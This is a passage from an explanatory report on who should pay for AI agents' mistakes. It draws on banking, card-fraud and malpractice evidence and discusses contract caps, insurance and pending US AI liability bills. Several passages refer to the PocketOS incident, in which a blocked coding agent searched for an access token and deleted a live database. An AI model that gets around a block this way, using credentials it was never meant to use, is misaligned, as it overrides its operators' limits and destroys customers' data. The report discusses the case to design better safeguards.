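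Developers' marketing suggests what they think buyers want. In September 2026, Anthropic promoted new models whose safeguards would interrupt users less often, with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI warned that its own safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks. Better safeguards raise fewer false alarms, so fewer interruptions don't necessarily make a model less safe. But customers notice false alarms and may never notice that a safeguard prevented an accidental deletion, so a developer can more easily charge for removing interruptions than for preventing accidents.

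## What liability changed in banking, medicine and other fields

Economic models predict that a company spends more on safety when it bears more of the loss. Researchers can test this where a legislature or card network changed who pays, or where two countries had different rules for the same technology.

### Who paid for disputed cash withdrawals

In the 1980s and early 1990s, British and American banks ran similar cash machines under different rules. If an American customer denied making a withdrawal, federal rules required the bank to refund it unless it could show that the customer had authorized it. British banks often refused to pay, insisting that their systems could not be wrong. They said that the customer was lying or mistaken, or had been robbed by a friend or relative.

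*Why Cryptosystems Fail*, by the computer security researcher Ross Anderson, surveyed how banks' systems failed and traced most fraud to implementation errors and bad management rather than code-breaking. *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (Anderson, 2015) gives examples. Some banks wrote an encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without linking it to the account number, so a thief could put someone else's account number on his own card and withdraw that person's money with his own PIN. Banks also printed full account numbers on receipts.

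American banks put video cameras in many of their machines, which helped them check who had withdrawn the money. British banks had less reason to investigate. In later work with Tyler Moore, Anderson argued that British banks spent more on security than American ones and still suffered more fraud, because their staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously, so they became careless. Liability may therefore affect both the size of a company's security budget and how well the company spends it.

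This evidence comes from two countries that differed in more than their refund rules, and it is mostly case histories rather than comparable loss figures. Anderson was also an expert witness for the customers when 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million. But the British banks were clearly wrong to be so confident. They eventually admitted an error rate of one in 34,000, or about 30,000 of the country's billion transactions a year. One taxi driver was charged with stealing £50 from a colleague after a withdrawal she denied making. The case collapsed when the defense asked for the bank's security records.

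British banks used to treat a valid PIN as proof that the customer had made a withdrawal, and cloud providers' terms treat a valid access key in much the same way. In 1993 the banks formally conceded that a computer record of a card and PIN was not proof by itself. Similarly, a log showing that a cloud customer's token was used to delete a database doesn't prove that anyone at the company wanted it deleted. But the cloud customer has a weaker case than the bank customers did, because it chose to run the agent that used the token.

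### Chip readers, and fraud that moved online

Card networks later used liability to make shops adopt a particular safeguard, the chip reader. Criminals can copy a card's magnetic strip much more easily than its chip. Under rules that took effect in Britain in January 2005 and in most US shops in October 2015, a shop without a chip reader generally bore the loss if someone paid there with a counterfeit of a chip card. The card's issuer had usually borne that loss before, and still did if the original card had no chip.

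The number of US locations that accepted chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to about 3.7 million in 2019, according to Visa. At shops that had upgraded, counterfeit fraud fell by 87% between September 2015 and March 2019. Gas stations got an extension for their pumps, eventually until April 2021, and many kept their old card readers for years. This suggests that the deadline mattered, although upgrading a pump also cost more than replacing a shop's card reader.

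Fraud then grew where chips gave no protection. These figures come from the Federal Reserve and from APACS, the British payments association.

| Type of card fraud | Around the time of the change | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, in person | $3.68 billion (2015) | $2.91 billion (2016) | −21% |
| US, online and other remote payments | $3.40 billion (2015) | $4.57 billion (2016) | +34% |
| Britain, in shops | £219 million (2004) | £99 million (2008) | −55% |
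| Britain, online, phone and mail | £151 million (2004) | £328 million (2008) | +118% |
| British cards used abroad | £93 million (2004) | £230 million (2008) | +149% |

Criminals copied the magnetic strips of British cards and used the copies in countries without chip readers. Total fraud on British cards rose from £505 million to £610 million. Some of the increase in online fraud would have happened anyway because people were shopping online more. There is also no comparison group of similar shops that never faced the new liability rule, so the figures can't separate the effect of liability from the effect of better technology.

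An agent's mistakes won't move to new targets as fraud did, because an agent that deletes the wrong database isn't looking for a victim. But an agent that is blocked may try another way to reach its goal, as the PocketOS agent did when it searched for a token.

### Patient safety after malpractice caps

Many US states cap what a court can award an injured patient for pain and suffering. A cap reduces what doctors, hospitals and their insurers pay for mistakes, so if liability makes them careful, patients should suffer more mistakes after a state adopts a cap.

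Zabinski and Black (2022) found such an increase in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, which compared hospitals in five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with hospitals in states that did not. A review in the online law journal Jotwell describes an earlier version with 26 comparison states, in which preventable injuries rose by 10% to 15% after the caps. The increase was gradual, and deaths did not noticeably rise. The UCLA Center for Health Policy Research (2022) puts the increase at 16%, citing what it considers the best available research.

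Zabinski and Black relied on hospital billing records, which miss many injuries. They also acknowledge that some other change in health care or regulation could explain the increase in the five states.

The size of the effect is surprising because so few negligent injuries lead to compensation. According to Jotwell, only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and one in six valid claims brings no payment. When a claim is paid, the money usually comes from insurance, and a doctor's premium rarely depends on that doctor's own record. A cap limits only part of the payment in those few cases.

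Most other studies have found little or no effect. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) used national hospital discharge records and found no evidence that care got worse after states capped damages. It also found signs of improvement where states began to hold doctors to higher clinical standards. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) adds that this improvement came in areas where care had been poor. The standards the law sets for doctors may therefore affect the quality of care more than the amount courts can award against them.

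Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps generally did not harm patients. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members may benefit from caps, funded the review. Outside obstetrics, the review lists only one other study that found more harm after caps, and its design was similar enough to Zabinski and Black's to support a causal interpretation. Many of the studies measured deaths, which did not noticeably rise in Zabinski and Black's data either. The results therefore conflict less than they first seem to, and many of the studies that found no effect may have been too imprecise to detect one.

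One study in the review looked at active-duty patients on US military bases, who cannot sue for malpractice. Frakes and Gruber found that this immunity reduced hospital spending and found no evidence that it worsened birth outcomes. However, military doctors still answer to their superiors, so they can face other penalties for poor work.

Care may have improved where states limited joint and several liability, the rule that lets a patient collect the whole award from any one defendant. Courtemanche and Garuccio count six findings of better obstetric outcomes after states limited the rule, three of no effect and none of worse outcomes. Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod, who reported one of the six, suggest that doctors take more care when they can't leave the hospital to pay. A tool vendor that expects a richer model developer to pay might likewise take more care if each company owed only its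 own share. But an injured outsider would then lose whatever a bankrupt vendor couldn't pay.

Less liability could also save lives by making useful products cheaper. Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, describes a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd that linked state liability reforms to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000, excluding road deaths. Rubin and Shepherd suggest that lower prices let people buy more medicine and safety equipment. But many accidents involve no doctor or manufacturer to sue, so other changes in those states may explain part of the decline.

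### Whether liability stops useful products

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, studied large US manufacturers in the 1980s. At low and moderate levels, higher liability costs went with more research and more new products, but at very high levels the relationship reversed. Critics argue that product liability discourages companies from developing new products, and the study supports this only at those very high levels. At the sample average, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%, for example from 4% to 4.6%.

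The main weakness is that innovation can also cause liability. A company that launches many untested products may face more claims and pay more for insurance. Viscusi accepts that cause and effect are difficult to separate, and he is more worried than these averages might suggest. He argues that courts are harder on new technologies than on familiar ones, even when the new ones may be safer.

Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, could better isolate the effect because states reduced doctors' liability at different times. In the working-paper version, patenting of medical instruments fell by about 14% when states capped damages. Doctors who fear lawsuits want equipment that prevents injuries, so manufacturers have more reason to invent it. Patent counts don't measure patient safety, but liability could encourage developers to build safer AI agents in the same way if customers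 can tell which tools have better safeguards.

Liability did much more damage to innovation when it fell on a distant supplier. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studied what happened after Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Its implants had broken apart inside patients, who then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from all of them. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but its defense took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

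DuPont and several other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo used 46,645 patents from 1985 to 1995 to compare patenting of implants with patenting of other medical devices. They left out jaw and breast implants, the products at the center of the lawsuits. Patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices after 1990. Foreign companies, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers, did not cut back as much as American ones. This difference makes a general loss of interest in implants a less likely explanation, though it doesn't rule it out.

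The paper includes a simple model of why a supplier leaves a market. Suppose customers value a unit of material at between $0 and $1, and it costs nothing to produce. Without liability, the supplier charges $0.50 and half of the customers buy. If each sale carries an expected liability of $0.40, the price rises to $0.70 and only 30% buy. Once the expected liability passes $1, no customer will pay enough to cover it, and the supplier leaves. It can keep selling the same material for other uses, so its research need not suffer. In the data, patenting of polymers did not fall, even at DuPont.

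In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability unless they took part in designing or producing the implants. Patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but their estimate excludes any injuries patients avoided because fewer new devices reached them.

They think the same thing could happen in AI, since large suppliers serve many small companies that might go bankrupt after a serious accident. Like DuPont, a model developer sells a general-purpose input to companies whose products it doesn't design. But agents are a large part of what developers sell, whereas implants were a trivial part of DuPont's business, so a developer would lose far more by withdrawing altogether. It might instead refuse to serve small companies that handle patient records, or demand indemnities and proof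 of insurance from them, as many of the suppliers that stayed in the implant market did.

When lawsuits targeted the manufacturers themselves, the damage to innovation was more limited. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020, 16 of which faced large groups of lawsuits. These companies became about 40% less likely to submit a new product for approval in the affected categories while the cases lasted, typically about seven years. Competitors in those categories also slowed down, by about half as much. New products returned to their earlier rate around the second year after the cases ended, and there was no such decline in other product categories.

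Devices that companies introduced during or after the lawsuits also seem to have been safer. A smaller share of their reported problems involved injury or death, and companies filed more safety-related patents during the cases. But the researchers did not know how often doctors used each device, so they couldn't calculate accident rates. The legal process may partly explain the delay in new products, because companies worry that a safer redesign will look like an admission that the old design was defective. A coding-tool vendor facing a long lawsuit might hesitate to fix its approval screen for the same reason.

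Protecting users can also make them less careful. Since 1994, US law has generally exempted makers of small aircraft from liability once an aircraft is 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, a study of private aviation, used that cutoff to test how owners and pilots respond when they can no longer sue the manufacturer. Accidents became less likely after aircraft passed the age limit, and owners and pilots appeared to take more care, even though pilots already had their own lives at stake. But older aircraft may differ from newer ones in other ways, and a business that lets an agent run unattended may respond differently from a pilot.

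Polinsky and Shavell (2009), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, go further and argue that product liability probably costs more than it is worth for widely sold products. They point out that research has not found that it improves safety significantly, that companies already lose sales when they harm customers, and that regulators set safety rules. This argument is weaker for AI agents, because customers can rarely compare how often different agents make serious mistakes, and few safety rules deal specifically with deleted data.

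### What carries over to AI agents

The chip reader is a good precedent for delayed deletion. In both cases, the company that would pay for the damage could adopt a known safeguard, and an outsider could easily check whether it had. Malpractice is a closer precedent for training a model to avoid destructive actions. Good care is harder to verify, most mistakes never lead to a claim, and insurance pays on behalf of the person who made the mistake. A modest increase in a developer's liability might therefore have little effect, even if a similar change for cloud providers worked quickly.

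All of this evidence is indirect. A direct test would have people delegate a task to an AI agent, randomly vary who pays for its mistakes, and measure how carefully people set its permissions and check its work. Most experiments on delegation to AI vary something else, such as how people give their instructions. Doctors and device makers also have moral and professional reasons for care because they can injure people, and those reasons may be weaker when the likely harm from an AI agent is a lost database.

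Banks also have much better records of their losses. A disputed card payment has an amount, a date and an account number, and the card network can see whether the shop used a chip reader. An agent's mistake may take up weeks of staff time and lead to canceled orders, and the companies involved may never agree on what caused it.

Most AI agents' errors are hidden, and evidence from medical devices suggests that hidden losses create little legal pressure. Between 1999 and 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration let some manufacturers report device problems in unpublished summaries, and it received 5.8 million reports this way. Galasso and Luo found that published reports made lawsuits more likely but additional hidden reports did not, because lawyers search the public database for potential cases.

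*Delegation Rights* proposes combining certification with liability rules to make failures traceable. Logs could make some errors, such as a deletion without the required approval, almost as easy to attribute as a payment at a shop without a chip reader. If an engineer approves a vague plan and the agent carries it out badly, the log will show what happened, but the companies will still have to argue about whose mistake it was.

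## Changing the allocation: contract terms and laws

A customer and a vendor can change who pays for an agent's mistakes by changing their contract. This doesn't help people who never signed it, such as patients, and small customers can rarely negotiate, so legislators are also considering laws.

### A separate cap for unauthorized actions

The simplest contract change is a super-cap, or higher liability limit, for actions the agent takes without authority, like the ones large customers negotiate for data breaches. The vendor would pay for more of the damage, so it would have more reason to build approval steps that an agent can't bypass. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, suppliers already often face a higher cap, or no cap, if they break a promise not to train models on a customer's data.

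The contract also has to define which actions are unauthorized. Buddle Findlay's *Agentic AI* advises customers to specify what the agent may do, which systems it may use, and what the vendor owes if the agent exceeds those limits. Bristows, another law firm, suggests stricter authorization for actions with more serious consequences. For example, an agent might edit a test file freely but need a person's approval to delete live data.

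Published contract templates vary in whom they protect. git.law's *Launching the Agentic MSA* offers a template for companies that sell agents and recommends the usual liability cap of 12 months' fees. Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no 327* describes model AI clauses for government buyers in Australia. Buyers must combine these clauses, published in March 2025, with other contract terms. SCL AI Group's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024) provides clauses for contracts affected by the EU's AI Act.

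A small company buying a coding tool could propose a clause like this:

> If the agent deletes or changes our data and nobody here requested or approved that action, you will pay our reasonable costs of restoring the data, including staff time, up to $50,000 per incident. This applies even if another clause excludes liability for lost data. If we had turned off the approval step for deletions, or left a key to live data where an agent that didn't need it could access it, the ordinary cap and exclusions apply unless we show that this did not contribute to the loss. You will keep records of the agent's commands, settings and approvals for a year, and send them to us within five days of a request.

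PocketOS would probably have recovered little under this clause, because it had left a powerful token in a file the agent could read. The clause would help a customer whose agent needed access to live data for its task and deleted more than it was asked to.

Vendors of off-the-shelf tools may refuse, but Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) expects suppliers to offer better terms as more businesses adopt agents.

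### What a $50,000 cap would change

The vendor with 10,000 customers had little reason to spend $2 million a year on an approval step that would prevent 40 of 50 yearly deletions. Raising its cap from $2,400 to $50,000 per incident changes the calculation. (The figures in this example are still invented.)

| | Cap of $2,400 | Cap of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most the vendor owes without the approval step | $120,000 | $2.5 million |
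| Most it owes with the approval step | $24,000 | $500,000 |
| Liability avoided | $96,000 | $2 million |

The avoided liability now covers the whole cost of the step, so even a small gain in customer loyalty makes it worth building. If only 80% of affected customers claimed, the vendor would avoid $1.6 million in liability. To break even, it would also need each prevented deletion to save $10,000 in lost profit, compared with $47,600 under the old cap.

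A limited increase in liability can work better than full liability. This vendor has $3 million in assets, so full liability would bankrupt it whether or not it built the step. With a cap of $50,000 per customer, it can pay the expected claims either way. But a faulty update that hit 1,000 customers at once could still cost it $50 million, so it would probably want a yearly limit as well.

Critics object that higher liability raises prices. In this example, the approval step and the extra claims would cost the vendor about $240 a year per customer, or 10% of the fee. The average customer's expected uninsured loss would fall by about $640, so most customers should accept the increase. But a customer with only $1,000 of data to lose would pay $240 for a benefit of a few dollars.

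The vendor could avoid this by selling the higher cap as an option. But if only half its customers bought it, the approval step would reduce the vendor's liability by only about $1 million, half of what the step costs.

### If customers take less care

The example assumes that customers keep restricting their agents' keys. Suppose this costs each customer $200 a year. If they all stop, the chance of a deletion rises from 0.5% to 1% without the approval step, and from 0.1% to 0.4% with it.

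| Precautions | Deletions a year | Losses | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted keys only (old cap) | 50 | $7.5 million | $2 million | $9.5 million |
| Restricted keys and approval step | 10 | $1.5 million | $4 million | $5.5 million |
| Approval step only | 40 | $6 million | $2 million | $8 million |

If customers stopped restricting keys, the higher cap would reduce the total cost by $1.5 million instead of $4 million. The vendor would also owe up to $2 million a year instead of $500,000, and might raise its price by another $150 per customer.

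A customer without insurance would probably still restrict its keys under a $50,000 cap, because it would bear $100,000 of each $150,000 loss. Restricting them would save it $300 a year in expected losses, more than the $200 cost. With a cap above about $83,000, the saving would fall below $200. With these figures, a cap between $50,000 and $83,000 gives both sides enough reason to take precautions.

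Nobody drafting a real contract will know these numbers so precisely, so it helps to make the higher cap depend on the customer's controls. A customer that leaves its keys exposed can then recover at most $2,400, however high the other cap is. The customer's insurer also has more reason to check the keys, since it could recover up to $50,000 from the vendor instead of $2,400 if they are secure.

Conditions can also defeat the purpose of the higher cap. A vendor could list 40 controls, knowing few customers would comply with them all. A short list that the parties can check against logs is safer, and customers shouldn't lose the higher cap over a lapse unrelated to the deletion.

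### Duties to restore data and keep logs

Cloud providers are well placed to take on a duty to restore data because they hold the copies. A contract could require the provider to keep deleted data for a week and restore it within 24 hours of a request, whoever caused the deletion. The provider would pay for the storage and would have a reason to delay deletions. Unlike a higher liability cap, this duty would reduce the loss itself, and nobody would have to prove fault first.

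Some customers need to delete data immediately, for example to comply with a privacy request. The provider could offer them a separate process that an agent can't complete alone.

Clifford Chance warns that customers without explicit contractual rights may be unable to see an agent's logs, suspend it in real time or get the supplier's help with an investigation. A duty to keep logs would encourage vendors to record approvals properly. Storage costs little, but logs may contain passwords and clients' data, so vendors would have to protect them. The contract could treat an action as unauthorized if the vendor can't produce the relevant record, since a vendor might otherwise be better off losing a log that shows its approval screen failed.

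### Strict liability for developers

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) is a model bill for US states. It would treat the most powerful general-purpose AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. An injured person would still have to prove a defect, but the court would consider whether the model let people approve individual actions and whether they could realistically use that control.

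The bill would void contract terms that limit these claims. It would also void terms that make others pay for claims against a developer, as OpenAI's May 2025 terms do. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them.

Developers would pay more under this bill, which would encourage better training and testing. But the bill relies on each state's existing product liability law, so the economic loss rule could still block a claim by a business that has lost only data and income. The bill would therefore help an injured patient much more than the dental software company.

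A narrower proposal, New Jersey's A5607, would make chatbot providers liable for users' injuries even if they had taken all reasonable care. The bill has been in an Assembly committee since October 19 (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*).

In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents. It would make the agents' developers and operators civilly and criminally liable (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*,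 2026).

More bills may follow in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. They are preparing proposals on AI companies' liability, according to a Reuters report cited in EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Some support could come from the industry. Stanciuc writes that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

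### Strict liability for deployers

A law could instead make the business that uses the agent liable. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault, discusses treating an AI agent like an employee of the company that deploys it. The company would then owe the agent's entire share of the damages as well as its own. Without such a rule, if a jury assigned the agent 30% of the fault for a patient's $200,000 injury, the patient might be unable to collect that share, $60,000, from anyone.

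This would encourage deployers to restrict agents' permissions and review risky actions. It would also close a loophole that the legal scholar Noam Kolt identifies, as Blycha and colleagues explain. A principal's liability in agency law depends partly on how much control it exercises, so a company might reduce its liability by supervising its agent less.

A small deployer can't retrain the model, and the cost of a serious accident could bankrupt it. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would discourage the use of agents if companies had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, would let deployers ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

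### Small companies and open-weight models

Strict liability for developers is hardest to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer may earn nothing from a user whose agent causes damage, so it can't include the risk in a fee. It also can't force that user to install a safer version. Like the suppliers that stopped selling materials for medical implants, some developers might stop releasing their models.

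The Future of Life Institute tries to limit this effect in a second model bill, which would impose strict liability only for catastrophes, not for ordinary damage such as a deleted database. According to the institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the bill exempts startups, universities and deployers. A developer that releases a powerful model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from modified versions.

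This protects small companies better than it protects open-weight releases, because a developer might still decide that five years of responsibility for everyone else's modifications is too risky. Foreign developers could also be hard to sue. The AI LEAD Act would require them to appoint a US representative to receive lawsuits, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary. But banning a developer that refuses won't remove copies people have already downloaded.

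### Responsibility for each layer

Blycha and colleagues would assign liability to whoever controls the layer of the system that failed. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic would be liable for the model's training, Anysphere for the approval step, Railway for the token design and deletion delay, and PocketOS for where it kept the token. Each company would have a reason to improve the part it controls. Kolt would also consider who has the resources to compensate victims, which could shift more of the cost to large developers.

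*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to how specifically each party intended the harmful output. A developer shapes a model's general behavior, while a deployer may design a service for particular users. When nobody intended the specific output, responsibility would depend on whether a reasonable alternative design existed and whether the company had warned about known harms. For a deletion nobody requested, this test is close to ordinary product liability.

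The main drawback of assigning liability by layer is the investigation it requires. All four layers contributed to the PocketOS deletion, and a claimant might need records from four companies to divide the blame. Joint and several liability would spare the claimant this work but could leave a small tool vendor waiting for repayment from a much larger developer.

### Protection for certified companies

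Fathom, a group that promotes independent checks of AI systems, wants AI developers to get some protection from lawsuits if they meet a higher safety standard. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a voluntary system in which independent organizations would certify developers. Developers would pay for certification and adopt the required safeguards, and injured people might receive less compensation.

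California's SB 813 originally gave certified developers moderate protection from liability. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but the claimant could have offered evidence that it hadn't. The bill became law in September 2026. The official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) no longer mentions this protection, only a process for selecting and overseeing the organizations that assess AI systems. Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study of such organizations, due in November.

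Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI backed, would protect developers more and require less of them. According to PPC Land, Senator Bill Cunningham's bill would shield a developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that had published both documents would be protected even if it had been careless. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. The bill's last listed action is its referral to a committee in February (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026).

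Illinois has since enacted a different law, SB 315, which requires large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Shielding certified companies from liability could lead them to do only what the standard requires. If certification requires an approval step but not delayed deletion, for example, a certified company gains little legal protection by adding the delay. Trout and colleagues warn that blanket immunity for certified companies would replace liability insurance with a cruder measure of safety. Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, whereas a certifier may collect its fee even if its assessment is wrong.

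A rebuttable presumption is a reasonable compromise if regulators update the standard often and developers can't choose the most lenient certifier. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill gives less weight to standards, because complying with one would not be enough to defeat a claim.

### Compulsory insurance

A law could require companies to insure against damage their agents cause, as most US states require of drivers. This could solve the problem of the vendor that has $3 million in assets but is liable for all its customers' losses. If insurers charged only for expected claims, full cover would cost the vendor $7.5 million a year without the approval step and $1.5 million with it, so spending $2 million on the step would save it $6 million in premiums.

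The premium and the step would together cost $350 per customer. This incentive depends on insurers being able to observe the safeguard, so compulsory insurance suits approval steps and delayed deletion better than model training.

Requiring insurance could also drive small vendors out of the market. Testudo did not initially plan to insure AI vendors, and other insurers may exclude losses that begin in the underlying model. If a law required cover that nobody sells, only companies with enough money to insure themselves could operate. Legislators could start with a modest minimum and let vendors provide another financial guarantee instead of insurance. Blycha and colleagues describe a plan by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach that would require a surety bond, a financial guarantee of payment, for the highest level of agent registration.

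### Losses no company can pay

The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill would apply when a model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or causes $1 billion in property damage. Victims wouldn't need to prove a defect. But liability can't fully compensate them if the losses exceed the developer's assets and insurance.

Trout and colleagues suggest that developers form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that its members own. Each developer would pay into a shared fund and could lose money through another's mistake, so members would have a reason to set common safety rules and inspect one another. Nuclear power companies already have such a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. But an AI mutual would have few members, and one disaster could use up its funds. Members might also hesitate to impose rules that slow down their own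 products.

The government could cover losses above what the industry can pay. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, insurers cover about the first $500 million of losses from a nuclear accident, nuclear companies together cover the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Under the same limits, a $20 billion AI disaster would cost insurers $500 million, developers $13 billion and taxpayers $6.5 billion.

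If five developers shared the $13 billion equally, each would pay $2.6 billion, including the four that hadn't caused the disaster. This would encourage them to watch one another, but the developer at fault would have less incentive to prevent the disaster unless the scheme charged riskier members more.

Investors could cover another part by buying catastrophe bonds, which lose value if a specified disaster happens. These bonds currently provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, and they are expensive because investors must put up all the money in advance. Someone would still need to assess each developer's risk before investors could price the bonds.

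Free government support can make companies less careful. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that this happened under the US terrorism insurance program, which they describe as a straight subsidy. The nuclear scheme, by contrast, has earned the government a modest amount of money. A government that covers AI disasters could charge developers premiums and require security measures in return.

Gabriel Weil, one of the paper's coauthors, proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. Courts would award larger punitive damages for accidents that could have been much worse. For example, if an accident had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage, a court could add $100 million to the award. The developer could pay that amount, but the court would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that didn't happen.
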